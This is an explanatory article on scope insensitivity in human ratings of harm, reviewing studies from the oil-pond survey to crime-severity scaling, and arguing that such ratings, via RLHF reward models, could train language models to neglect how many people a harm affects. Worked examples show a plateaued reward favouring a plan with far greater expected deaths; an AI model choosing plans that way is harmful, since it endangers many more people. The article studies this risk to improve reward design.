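# Scope insensitivity in human ratings of harm and its effect on the rewards that train language models

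## Scope insensitivity, and how ratings become a reward

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency to judge or value a harm with little regard to how many people or animals it affects, or how much they lose. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised the possibility in 1986 as a flaw in surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature. It has since become a concern in training language models, because developers use human judgements of a model's replies to compute the reward that the model learns to maximise. If people give much the same answer for ten deaths as for ten million, the reward may also be much the same.

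### The oil-pond study

The best-known evidence comes from a survey about migratory waterfowl, which sometimes land in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States and die there. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area for the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to cover such ponds with wire netting. Each shopper saw one randomly assigned version of the questionnaire, which said the covers would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The median was $25 in all three groups.

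Economists call the amount people say they would pay for an improvement their *willingness to pay*, and treat it as a measure of the improvement's value. By that measure, people who read of 2,000 birds valued each bird at four cents, while those who read of 200,000 valued each at less than a twentieth of a cent.

Household budgets limit payments, so a hundredfold rise would be unrealistic. The team tested only whether more birds would bring in more money. Of 1,205 completed questionnaires, 855 remained after the team removed protest answers, non-numeric answers and outliers. Two tests comparing the full distributions of answers found no significant difference between any two versions. Statistical models of the average answer mostly agreed, although one of the two model forms gave a higher result for the 200,000-bird version, at a marginal level of significance. Answers varied widely between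 people, so the survey could have missed a modest rise. A rough calculation from the published spreads puts the true difference between the smallest and largest versions between −$21 and +$37. Even a $37 rise would be an increase of less than half for a hundred times as many birds.

The funding and the wording of the questionnaire are both reasons to be careful with the result. Exxon paid for the work after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, when the company expected damage claims that would rest on surveys of this kind. In the 2010 edition, one author writes that Exxon gave no guidance on what to study, while another recalls that it had circulated a list of research ideas and that the team responded to several of them. The questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration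 route. People who went by the percentages had almost no reason to answer the 2,000-bird and 20,000-bird versions differently. But the same team found the same pattern in a companion experiment with 1,607 people, where those who valued a programme against all oil spills offered no more than those who valued a programme against small spills alone.

### What it means to miss the size of a harm

The phrase "scope insensitivity" covers three different failures in how people judge *harm magnitude*, the size of a harm on a countable measure such as the number of people killed or injured. A person's judgement may show no response to harm magnitude. It may show a weak response, rising with magnitude but too slowly. Or it may hit a ceiling, rising with magnitude up to some point and then staying flat. The invented ratings below, on a scale where 100 is the worst, illustrate all three.

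| People killed | No response | Weak response | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| 10,000,000 | 70 | 70 | 80 |

Whether the weak response is a mistake depends on the moral standard applied. It is far too weak for someone who thinks every death counts equally, and perhaps about right for someone who thinks each further death adds less. The other two columns are harder to defend, because anyone who thinks more deaths are worse must reject a rating that stays the same as the number of deaths rises.

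The oil-pond survey cannot show whether shoppers ignored the number of birds or had already reached the most they would pay. The smallest number it used was 2,000, and shoppers might well have paid more for 200 birds than for 20 but reached their limit before 2,000.

A person with a weak response still puts harms in the right order, so they can supply good *ordinal* data for training a model, which record only which of two items is worse. Their ratings are misleading as *cardinal* data, which also record how much worse, because the "Weak response" column puts 1,000 deaths and 100,000 deaths only ten points apart. Harms above a ceiling all get the same rating, so the ratings no longer show which is worse.

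Answers also depend on whether people see the items alone or together. In *separate evaluation* a person judges one item alone, as each shopper did, while in *joint evaluation* they judge several side by side. Kevin Boyle, a co-author of the bird study, argues in the foreword to the 2010 edition that separate evaluation is unusually hard, because shoppers in a real market can see the alternatives. He cites later work in which people who chose among several levels of damage responded more to its size. So when people evaluating items separately give similar answers for different numbers, they may still care about the numbers but find a single number hard to judge by itself.

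### From a judgement to a reward

Developers use human judgements to train language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (latest version November 2026). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect judgements of model replies and train a *reward model*, a network that gives any reply a single score, to predict those judgements. Then they have the language model write replies, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. During this last step, the language model is called the *policy*.

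A *rater* is a person who judges a model's replies. Raters can give feedback by scoring a reply on a scale, criticising it in words or writing a better one, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). In the standard procedure, though, they see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one.

Comparing two replies is joint evaluation, which should make raters more sensitive to the size of a harm. But it helps only when the two replies differ in the size of the harm at stake. Since both answer the same prompt, raters may seldom see a harm to ten people next to a harm to ten million.

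A pile of choices contains no scores, so developers need a rule for getting from one to the other. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the share of raters who prefer one reply to a difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies. If 75 of 100 raters prefer reply A, the left side is 0.75, so exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) must equal one third, and the gap r(A) − r(B) is ln 3, or about 1.1. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a split of 99 to 1 gives a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. Lambert points out that only gaps are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any predicted choice.

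In practice, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each comparison, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Over the hundred choices in the example, the average penalty is lowest when the gap is ln 3, so training pushes the gap toward that value.

The gap therefore measures how far raters agree and contains no direct information about how much worse B is. If 75 of 100 raters prefer the reply with clearer paragraphs in one comparison, and 75 of 100 prefer the reply that endangers fewer people in another, the formula assigns a gap of 1.1 to both. The ratings are ordinal, so the sizes of the differences in reward come from how much raters disagree, even though the reward looks cardinal.

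Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that a 75 percent choice can count as a weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. They worry that the same percentage can also arise when raters have no view at all or were swayed by the wording. People often build a judgement on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the problem to an old assumption that all preferences can be quantified and measured. The shoppers near Atlanta fit that assumption poorly, because they readily gave dollar figures that did not measure what they were supposed to.

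The last step uses the reward with a brake on it. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from which training started, the *reference model*, and penalise the policy for straying from it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity that training maximises, which for a single reply is:

score = reward − β × (log of the reply's probability under the policy − log of its probability under the reference model)

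The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. With β at 0.1, a reply that the policy produces ten times as often as the reference model would incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. A reward gap of 1.1 easily outweighs that. When two replies earn the same reward, only the penalty separates them, and it moves the policy back towards what the reference model would have written.

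Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, note that this method captures equivalent preference relationships from the data, so leaving out the reward model would not by itself correct judgements that barely change with the scale of harm.

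### Who does the rating in 2026

People now supply only some of the judgements. The rest come from *AI raters*, language models that do the same job, partly because they cost less. According to Lambert, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while an AI rater's comparison costs less than one cent.

AI raters generally work from written criteria. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, an AI rater picks whichever of two replies better fits a principle from a written list. A *rubric* is narrower. It is a checklist with a weight on each item, often written for one particular prompt. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in areas where answers can't be checked automatically. *PReMISE* (2026) reports a growing body of work that uses rubrics as the training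 signal. Developers can do without raters in mathematics and much of programming, where automatic checks exist, but most judgements of harm can't be checked this way.

People outside the leading AI companies cannot tell how much of a model's reward still rests on human judgements of harm, because the companies' practices are opaque. According to Lambert, AI has largely replaced people in writing example answers. Academic studies find that AI-made comparisons perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Some research favours sending the hard cases to people and the rest to AI raters. People also influence AI ratings indirectly, since they write many of the principles and AI raters learn from human text. Experiments are needed to show how well AI raters track the size of a harm.

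Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are the reverse. This may understate the human bias in ratings of harm. Collecting more ratings reduces the noise in their average, but it doesn't remove a bias that most raters share, such as giving similar ratings to harms of very different sizes.

Written criteria have a version of the same problem, whoever applies them. Lambert reproduces instructions for writing science rubrics that give an item for a common mistake a weight of −1 or −2. If a rubric had a similar item, weighted −2, for advice that endangers people, and the AI rater marked only whether the mistake occurred, a reply that endangers ten people would lose the same two points as one that endangers ten million. Such a reward is *piecewise-constant*, meaning that it takes one value over a wide range of harm magnitudes and then jumps to another.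 Each flat stretch is a *plateau*. Human ratings and comparisons can also produce plateaus, under conditions that take some mathematics to state.

When outcomes are uncertain, a plateau in the reward can make training favour the deadlier plan. Suppose the reward is 0 for a plan that kills nobody and −2 for any plan that kills ten people or more. One plan kills ten people for certain. Another has a 50% chance of killing ten million people and a 50% chance of killing nobody. The first plan gets a reward of −2 and the second gets −1 on average, so training favours the second, although its expected toll is five million deaths.

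### The suspected chain

The concern about language models is that raters barely respond to the size of a harm, that the reward model learns this insensitivity, and that the policy then neglects size in its own choices. Each of these claims could be true without the next, so each needs its own evidence.

The oil-pond study is only preliminary evidence for the claim about raters. Its participants each saw one number of birds and said how much they would pay to save them, whereas a rater at an AI company usually compares two pieces of text. Testing the claim requires an experiment that changes only the number of victims, in a task like the one raters do.

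Even if raters judge harm to many people much like harm to a few, a reward model may still distinguish them, because it starts out as a language model and may carry over some sense of numbers from its earlier training. Results from Christian and colleagues are weak evidence against this. They had ten openly available reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and the scores separated good answers more finely than bad ones. The researchers suggest that this may suit training, which favours the highest-scoring replies, but harmful replies would fall at the bottom of the scale, where scores are closer together. The evidence is weak because these were one-word answers to a cheerful question, none of them varied the number of people harmed, and the finer separation moved from positive words to negative ones when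 the researchers made the question negative.

The claim about the policy is the hardest to test, because the reward is only one influence on the policy. A reference model that already gives weight to large numbers would keep the policy near that behaviour, even where the reward plateaus. A finished model that treats ten deaths and ten million alike may have learned to do so from human writing, before it was trained on ratings. Only a comparison of the model before and after that training could distinguish the effect of the ratings from that of the writing.

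## Experiments that vary the size of a harm

The simplest way to test whether people respond to the size of a harm is to change one number in a description and keep the rest the same. Psychologists and economists have done this with polluted water, refugee camps, endangered animals, sick children and a dentist's patients. Some asked participants how much they would pay, and others asked how much good a rescue would do or how harshly to punish a wrongdoer. People's answers often rise too slowly with the numbers, sometimes do not rise at all, and occasionally fall.

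### Paying for safer water

Mitchell and Carson (1986) studied an unusually wide range of risk from drinking water. They interviewed 230 people in Herrin, Illinois, about trihalomethanes, chemicals that chlorinated water can contain and that slightly raise the risk of cancer. The interviewers showed people a risk ladder, a chart that compares an unfamiliar risk with familiar ones, and asked what they would pay to reduce the risk from trihalomethanes. In the figures usually quoted from the study, willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23 when the risk of death rose about 600-fold.

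The payment rose about fourfold, so people responded to the size of the risk, but weakly. If each tenfold rise in risk multiplied the payment by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.65. The people of Herrin were judging a danger to themselves and their neighbours, so indifference towards distant victims can't explain their weak response.

Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found that it had no effect on people's answers.

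### The same rescue in a larger tragedy

Another design keeps the number of lives saved constant and varies the number of people in danger. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, told 162 students about Rwandan refugees in Zaire who would die of a water-borne disease without clean water. A small country could send a plane with water-purifying equipment that would keep about 1,500 of the sick alive each day. In some descriptions the plane would go to a camp of 11,000 people, and in others to a camp of 250,000. Each student read all the descriptions, one to a page.

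On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They chose to send the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

The team called this *psychophysical numbing*, by analogy with the way people notice a faint light in a dark room but miss it in a bright one. Later writers mostly say *psychic numbing*. In an earlier study of how people perceive the death tolls of wars, a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about three times as large, as if people had taken the square root. If the same square-root rule applied to the camps, saving 1,500 people in a camp of 11,000 would shrink the felt size of the tragedy from 104.9 to 97.5, a drop of 7.4. Saving 1,500 in a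 camp of 250,000 would shrink it from 500 to 498.5, a drop of only 1.5.

In another study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 165 students imagined running a charity that funds medical research. They read about three diseases, which had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people in the past year. For each disease, they stated the smallest number of lives a new treatment would have to save to merit $10 million. About 65% required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Slovic (2024) points out in *Valuing life* that the medians work out to $1,111 per life for the least deadly disease and $100 for the deadliest. Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases, with a median of 100 lives.

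*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both attempts to repeat the study with the planes found the same result as the original. In the other original study, 54 students compared rescuing 4,500 refugees with a roads or jobs programme at home, and favoured the rescue more strongly when the refugees' camp was small. All three attempts to repeat that study found a stronger preference for the rescue when the camp was large. Numbing therefore seems reliable when people rate one rescue after another, but it may reverse when they compare a rescue with something else.

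### One victim against many

Slovic argues that concern can decline, not just level off, as the number of victims grows. This decline is now called *compassion fade*. He describes a study by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who asked people in Israel to help pay for cancer treatment. Some participants saw a picture of eight children who needed $300,000, and others saw just one of those children, who needed the same amount. Donations were much larger for the single child. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll et al., 2014) reports a drop with only two children, with donations averaging 37.7 Swedish kronor for a single child and 26.3 for a pair. People in the single-child groups also reported more positive feelings, and that difference statistically accounted for the difference in donations.

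Several larger studies have not found that people respond more strongly to a single victim than to many. In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) showed 924 Americans an appeal for one poor mother, for five, for millions, or for millions with one as an example. The four versions produced no significant differences in feelings, donations, support for government aid or willingness to volunteer. A second experiment, with 1,085 people, compared an appeal for a starving girl called Rokia with a nearly identical appeal for girls across Kenya, and again found no differences. A preregistered replication by Maier and colleagues also found no advantage for a single named victim over statistics about many.

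These results are evidence against compassion fade, but they do not show that people respond to the number of victims. In Hart and colleagues' experiments, an appeal for millions of people raised no more than an appeal for one. The samples may also have been too small to reveal a slight advantage for single victims. Each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size 0.11, but a meta-analysis of earlier work had estimated the average effect at 0.05.

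Donors have to give something up, but raters do not. *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* (Konis, Haran and colleagues, 2016) describes a task closer to a rater's, in which people judge someone's conduct. The researchers told 127 people about a dentist who postpones the appointments of patients in pain so that he can go fishing. The story mentioned one, three or ten patients. Participants then said how far they supported suspending his licence and suing him, and how much compensation each patient should receive.

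| Patients | Support for sanctions (average score) | Compensation per patient | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.72 | $2,562 | $2,562 |
| 3 | 3.23 | $981 | $2,943 |
| 10 | 4.15 | $1,444 | $14,444 |

Support for sanctions was lower when the dentist had harmed several people than when he had harmed one. It rose slightly between three patients and ten, but the rise was not statistically significant. The last column multiplies each average payment by the number of patients. Participants thought that ten patients should receive far more in total than one, even though they were less inclined to punish the dentist for harming ten.

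Konis and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in support for sanctions may have another explanation. A dentist with one patient waiting could easily have treated that patient and still gone fishing, so leaving may seem less excusable. In their follow-up, which removed this difference, a financial adviser leaves work early without selling his clients' shares, and each client loses $2,500. Among 91 participants, ratings of the hurt, the breach of trust and the adviser's guilt averaged 6.34 out of 10 with one client and 5.63 with five. But the researchers had told participants to consider each client's experience, so the result does not show that they thought five losses were less bad in total than one.

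Konis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants judged a financial fraud more severe, and more deserving of punishment, when it harmed three people than when it harmed thirty. Special sympathy for a single victim cannot explain the difference, because both versions had more than one victim.

### Why people respond so little

There are four main explanations, and they have different implications for raters.

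Kahneman, Ritov and David Schkade proposed that people judge by a *typical image*. Someone who reads about the oil ponds pictures a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, whether the number given is 2,000 birds or 200,000, and the feeling this picture arouses largely determines their answer.

*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) offers a related explanation that distinguishes valuing by feeling from valuing by calculation. People who rely on feeling respond to whether anything is at stake but hardly to how much, while people who calculate respond more evenly as the amount grows. Slovic adds that people pay less attention to each victim when there are several, so feeling may even weaken as the number of victims rises.

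People who donate may also be buying *moral satisfaction*, the warm glow of having done their duty. The amount they must give to get it depends on their income and temperament, not on the number of victims.

*Diminishing sensitivity* comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people decide when outcomes are uncertain. People judge gains and losses relative to a starting point, and each further unit matters less than the one before. A square-root rule has this property.

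| Explanation | Effect of more victims on the answer | When the pattern should change |
|---|---|---|
| Typical image | Little or none | When people have no victim to picture |
| Feeling that does not multiply | A jump from none to some, then little change or a fall | When people calculate |
| Moral satisfaction | None | When people judge without paying |
| Diminishing sensitivity | A rise that keeps slowing | When the starting point moves |

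In their best-known experiment, Hsee and Rottenstreich asked people what they would donate to save one panda or four. *Frozen by stress* (Li, Liu and Li, 2019) reports that people offered similar amounts for one and four when the presentation was rich in emotion, but significantly more for four when dots stood for the pandas. Moral satisfaction alone should have kept donations flat in both groups, and diminishing sensitivity alone should have produced the same gentle rise in both. The result fits the explanations based on the typical image and the limits of feeling, since both should matter less when people see only dots.

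That evidence still needs confirmation. FORRT, an organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, lists only one replication of this paper. That study repeated a different experiment from the paper, which compared gifts of music books with gifts of cash, and found the predicted effect at about half its original size.

Diminishing sensitivity predicts the wide gap in the students' ratings of aid to the refugee camps, whereas moral satisfaction and a typical image do not. The students were rating a plane that a foreign government would send, so they were not buying satisfaction with their own money. A dying refugee also looks much the same in a large camp as in a small one. The students thought the plane slightly more beneficial when other aid already met most of a camp's need (5.73) than when it met little (5.27). Diminishing sensitivity predicts this too, because it implies that each life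 counts for more when few people remain in danger.

A simpler rule would explain both results equally well. People may judge a rescue by the share of the remaining problem it would solve. In the large camps, the plane always met 2% of the total need for clean water, which is a tiny part of the shortfall when 95% of the need is unmet and more than a quarter when only 7% is.

The fourfold rise in the drinking-water study also fits diminishing sensitivity, and is hard to explain by moral satisfaction, which predicts no rise. People also respond weakly to quantity in ordinary purchases. Li and colleagues asked 248 people for the most they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten, and the averages were $51.80 and $58.53. Buying CDs doesn't involve picturing a victim or fulfilling a duty, although a buyer may reasonably want the second five CDs less than the first five.

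None of the four explanations accounts well for the dentist results. Diminishing sensitivity may make support for punishment rise more slowly as the number of patients grows, but it should never make support fall. Weaker feelings could make it fall, but participants reported almost the same sadness, anger and sympathy whatever the number of patients. Konis and colleagues suggest that the question order may have hidden a difference, because participants rated their feelings after they had a chance to punish the dentist.

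The link between feeling and giving is also less certain than it first appeared. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people, in which pictures and personal details of a child strengthened people's feelings but did not raise their donations. However, people who rated their feelings before choosing a donation gave more than people who rated them afterwards, so feelings may affect giving mainly when something draws attention to them.

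Scope insensitivity probably has more than one cause, and which one dominates matters for training. Moral satisfaction should hardly affect raters, because they pay nothing. With diminishing sensitivity, ratings would rise only weakly with the size of a harm but would still put harms in the right order. Judging by feeling or by a typical image would be worse for training, because harms of very different sizes could get the same score.

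### The dispute over surveys

Economists have argued about scope insensitivity for decades because governments and courts use surveys of willingness to pay, a method called *contingent valuation*, to value things that have no market price. Critics of the method said that respondents are inherently unresponsive to what they are paying for. One of their examples was a survey in four western US states, where people offered only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas than to protect one.

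Richard Carson, who had run the drinking-water study with Mitchell, became the best-known defender of the method. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) wrote that both sides agree a survey can produce insensitive answers, but disagree about whether good design, pretesting and interviewing can generally prevent them. Of the 22 studies in his review that had tested for sensitivity to scope, 16 found it, four did not and two gave mixed results. He put particular weight on two large surveys that used face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids, and whose results strongly rejected insensitivity. Parties to the *Exxon Valdez* case had funded both sides. Exxon paid for the oil-pond study, and the state of Alaska supported research by Carson.

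Carson's count is good evidence that people can respond to scope. It is much weaker evidence of how strongly they respond, because a survey passes the usual test if people reliably offer more for a larger benefit. In the drinking-water example, offers rose fourfold for a 600-fold change in risk. Writers on scope insensitivity quote these figures as a prime example of the bias, yet the paper they cite, Carson and Mitchell (1995), *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, reports a test that rejects insensitivity. They can both be right, because offers can rise enough to pass the test and still rise far less than the risk.

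In 1993 a panel of experts advising the US government set a stricter standard, under which it would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". The panel's wording did not specify how much response is adequate. In a 2012 article, William Desvousges, who had led the oil-pond study, and two colleagues proposed criteria for adequacy. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) says the 2012 article showed that nearly all earlier surveys lacked the data needed to apply those criteria.

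A reward could pass Carson's test and still train a model to choose plans with greater expected harm. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a small harm and 4 for a harm 600 times as large, which is roughly the pattern in the drinking-water study. One plan is certain to cause the small harm. Another has a one-in-five chance of causing the large harm and otherwise causes none. The second plan's average penalty is 0.8, compared with 1 for the first, so training would favour the second even though its expected harm is 120 times as great.

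### Whether a weak response is a mistake

The usual defence of weak responses to the size of a harm is that household budgets prevent people from paying in proportion to the number of animals. A reader commenting on *Scope insensitivity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and adds that people may be offering what they see as their fair share of the cost, and that this share need not grow with the number of animals.

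In the drinking-water study, proportional payments would have reached about $2,300. Most households could afford well over $15.23, so limited budgets are unlikely to explain all of the shortfall. Budgets explain even less when people spend nothing, as with the students who rated the rescue planes and the participants who judged the dentist.

A second defence is that the value of saving lives need not be proportional to their number. Slovic disagrees, and describes two standards he considers reasonable, neither of which makes each additional life count for less. In the first, every life has equal value, so the value of saving lives is proportional to the number saved. In the second, the last lives count for more than the earlier ones when further deaths would wipe out a whole people or species.

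Someone can still value saving the same number of lives more when fewer people are at risk, but must then accept that a person's life is worth less when many others are also in danger. Some people do accept something close to this. In the refugee study that later failed to replicate, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also asked their 54 students directly whether it was better to save 4,500 lives in a smaller or a larger camp. Nearly all the students had just confirmed that the number saved would be the same. About 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger one.

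At least some of the students seem to have held numbing as a considered opinion, rather than favouring the smaller camp for purely practical reasons. Only one mentioned riots, which scarce water might cause in a large camp. Seven mentioned the spread of disease, which might be faster in a large camp, but several of them used it as a reason to favour the larger one.

The case for calling the weak response a mistake would be stronger if people rejected it themselves once they saw their answers together. The evidence supports that claim, but not the further claim, made in some versions of the argument, that people then endorse proportionality. After the 165 students had set their requirements for the three diseases, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked them to rank three treatments side by side. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000 people dying each year. The others would save 15,000 out of 160,000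 and 20,000 out of 290,000. More than 60% ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by the proportion of deaths prevented.

At least a quarter of the students therefore contradicted themselves, since 65% had required treatments for deadlier diseases to save more lives and more than 60% ranked the treatments by lives saved. By the median requirements of the 65%, only the first treatment deserved funding, because it would save 10,000 people and needed to save 9,000. The third would save 20,000 but needed to save 100,000, yet most of the class ranked it first.

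A ranking can show that people think saving 20,000 lives is better than saving 10,000, but not that they think it is twice as good. The students also never saw their earlier answers next to their rankings, and nobody asked them to reconcile the two. Moche and colleagues came closer to testing proportionality by asking some people what they would give to buy a Christmas present for one poor child before asking what they would give for a group of 20. These people said they would give the group $89.92 on average, compared with $47.09 among people asked only about the group. In an earlier study by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, the same method also led people to give more to the group, but the amounts were still less than proportional to the number of children.

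These experiments therefore show that many people, when they compare outcomes directly, reject judgements of harm that stay the same or fall as deaths rise. This does not establish that people hold a moral standard, such as the equal value of every life, under which it would also be a mistake for judgements to rise more slowly than the number of deaths.

People who agree that their answers should differ more may still not know which answer to change. Moche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which encouraging people to deliberate made them more sensitive to numbers, but only because they gave less to a single identified victim. They did not give more to many victims, so charities would lose money. A reward model learns only the gaps between scores, so lowering the score for a small harm would work as well as raising the score for a large one.

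## How the form of the question changes judgements of size

People who give ten deaths the top score on a scale from 0 to 6 cannot give ten thousand deaths a higher score, however much worse they think them. Some of the scope insensitivity in ratings of harm may therefore come from the scale rather than the raters. This kind of scale is a *category scale*, which has a fixed top and bottom, usually with a verbal label at each end. The main alternative is *magnitude estimation*, in which people can answer with any number, giving one crime twice the number of another if they think it is twice as serious. Willingness to pay resembles magnitude estimation, because dollar amounts start at zero and have no upper limit.

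Removing the upper limit on ratings helps only somewhat, because people still respond weakly to the number of victims and their answers vary more from person to person.

### Punishment ratings and dollar awards

American juries sometimes order a company to pay *punitive damages*, a sum meant to punish it, on top of compensation for the person it injured. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) studied these awards in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, another study funded by Exxon. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each of them ten short descriptions of such cases. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars.

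The researchers then simulated juries. For each of 28 versions of the cases, they drew twelve answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They repeated this many times and checked how well one set of verdicts matched another. The typical correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars.

One explanation for the disagreement over dollar amounts is the lack of a *modulus*, a reference item to which the experimenter assigns a number. Without one, people choose their own starting points. One person might give a case 200 and another might give it 10. If both think a second case is two and a half times as bad, they will give it 500 and 25.

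This kind of disagreement is easy to remove afterwards by dividing each person's second answer by their first, which gives 2.5 for both. Taking logarithms also helps. Sunstein and colleagues accept another team's finding that the logarithms of real jury awards are fairly predictable, but reply that companies have to pay the awards in dollars. A developer who turns ratings into a reward can use the logarithms instead. Larger groups also help, as the correlation for dollars rose to 0.80 when each simulated jury had thirty people.

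The dollar awards did depend on harm. In four of the ten cases, the researchers varied the seriousness of the victim's injury and kept the company's behaviour the same. Outrage did not change. With the more serious injury, punishment ratings rose by only about 0.3 points on average, a small but statistically significant difference, while the average award rose by 61%, from $727,599 to $1,171,251. The study's technical report, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, describes this effect on awards as pronounced.

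These cases varied how badly one person was hurt rather than how many people were hurt, so they are only indirect evidence about scope. But they show that the wording of a question can matter as much as its response scale. People can reasonably think that a company behaved equally badly whether its product caused a minor burn or a severe one. Similarly, a rater who is asked how unacceptable a model's reply is may judge the behaviour and ignore the size of the harm.

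People agreed more when they used the category scale, but their ratings of serious cases were crowded together. Two of the cases against large companies had almost identical average punishment ratings, 4.95 and 4.92, while their median awards were $560,000 and $1.9 million. These medians are uncertain because the dollar answers varied so much.

Sunstein and colleagues suggest a way to get some of the benefits of both scales. A jury would rate how severely to punish the company, and a formula based on a large survey would convert the rating into dollars. In 25 of the 28 cases, this method came closer to the whole sample's median award than the simulated dollar juries did. In the typical case, the dollar juries' error was more than twice as large. The researchers tested the formula on the same cases they used to fit it, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is. The formula also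 cannot recover differences that the ratings fail to capture, so it would give the two companies above almost the same penalty.

### How fast seriousness grows

Magnitude estimation comes from the study of the senses. The psychologist S. S. Stevens had people put numbers on sensations such as brightness and loudness, and concluded that "equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios". If doubling the light makes a dim lamp look 1.3 times as bright, it should do the same for a strong one. This is Stevens's power law:

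felt size = k × (physical size)^a

The constant k depends on the units, and the exponent a determines how fast the sensation grows with the stimulus. With an exponent of 1, doubling the stimulus doubles the sensation. The exponent is about 1 for the length of a line, 0.33 for the brightness of a patch of light in the dark and 3.5 for electric shocks. The square-root rule for the death tolls of wars is a power law with an exponent of 0.5.

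In 1964 the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang applied magnitude estimation to crime. Nearly 800 police officers, students and juvenile court judges rated 141 offences, and the groups largely agreed, even on the numbers they gave. Normandeau (1966), in *Measurement of Delinquency in Montreal*, explains that Sellin and Wolfgang preferred this method to a category scale because raters choose their own numbers instead of working within a range set by the experimenter.

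Wolfgang later directed a survey of 60,000 American adults, reported in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Severity of Crime*. Interviewers told people that stealing a parked bicycle had a seriousness of 10 and asked them to rate other crimes in comparison. Each person rated 25 of the 204 crimes. Some of the 204 differed only in the number of victims, and the last column below gives the exponent implied by each pair of scores.

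| Crime and outcome | Score for 1 victim | Score for 20 victims | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in a public building, victims die | 43.9 | 72.1 | 0.17 |
| Factory pollutes a city's water, victims die | 19.9 | 39.1 | 0.23 |
| Factory pollutes a city's water, victims fall ill but need no treatment | 6.9 | 19.7 | 0.35 |
| Bomb in a public building, victims have injures that need no treatment | 33.0 | 30.5 | −0.03 |

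When the number of deaths in the fatal bombings rose by a factor of 20, the score rose by a factor of 72.1 / 43.9, or 1.64. The exponent is the power to which 20 must be raised to give 1.64, so it is ln 1.64 / ln 20, or about 0.17. At that rate, a bomb would have to kill about 66 people to seem twice as serious as one that killed a single person. If the same rate held far beyond the range of the survey, ten million deaths would seem only about ten times as serious as ten.

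A ceiling on the scale cannot explain these low exponents, because people could answer with any number. Limited budgets cannot explain them either, because nobody was paying. Yet the scores for deaths from polluted water grew at almost the same rate as the payments for safer water in Herrin, Illinois. In both cases, a tenfold increase in the harm multiplied the answer by about 1.7.

Part of each score reflects the crime itself rather than its outcome, which lowers the exponents. A bombing that injured nobody scored 24.5. Subtracting this leaves 19.4 for one death and 47.6 for twenty, which gives an exponent of 0.30. This is higher than the exponent without the subtraction, but still far below 1, the value at which every death would count equally.

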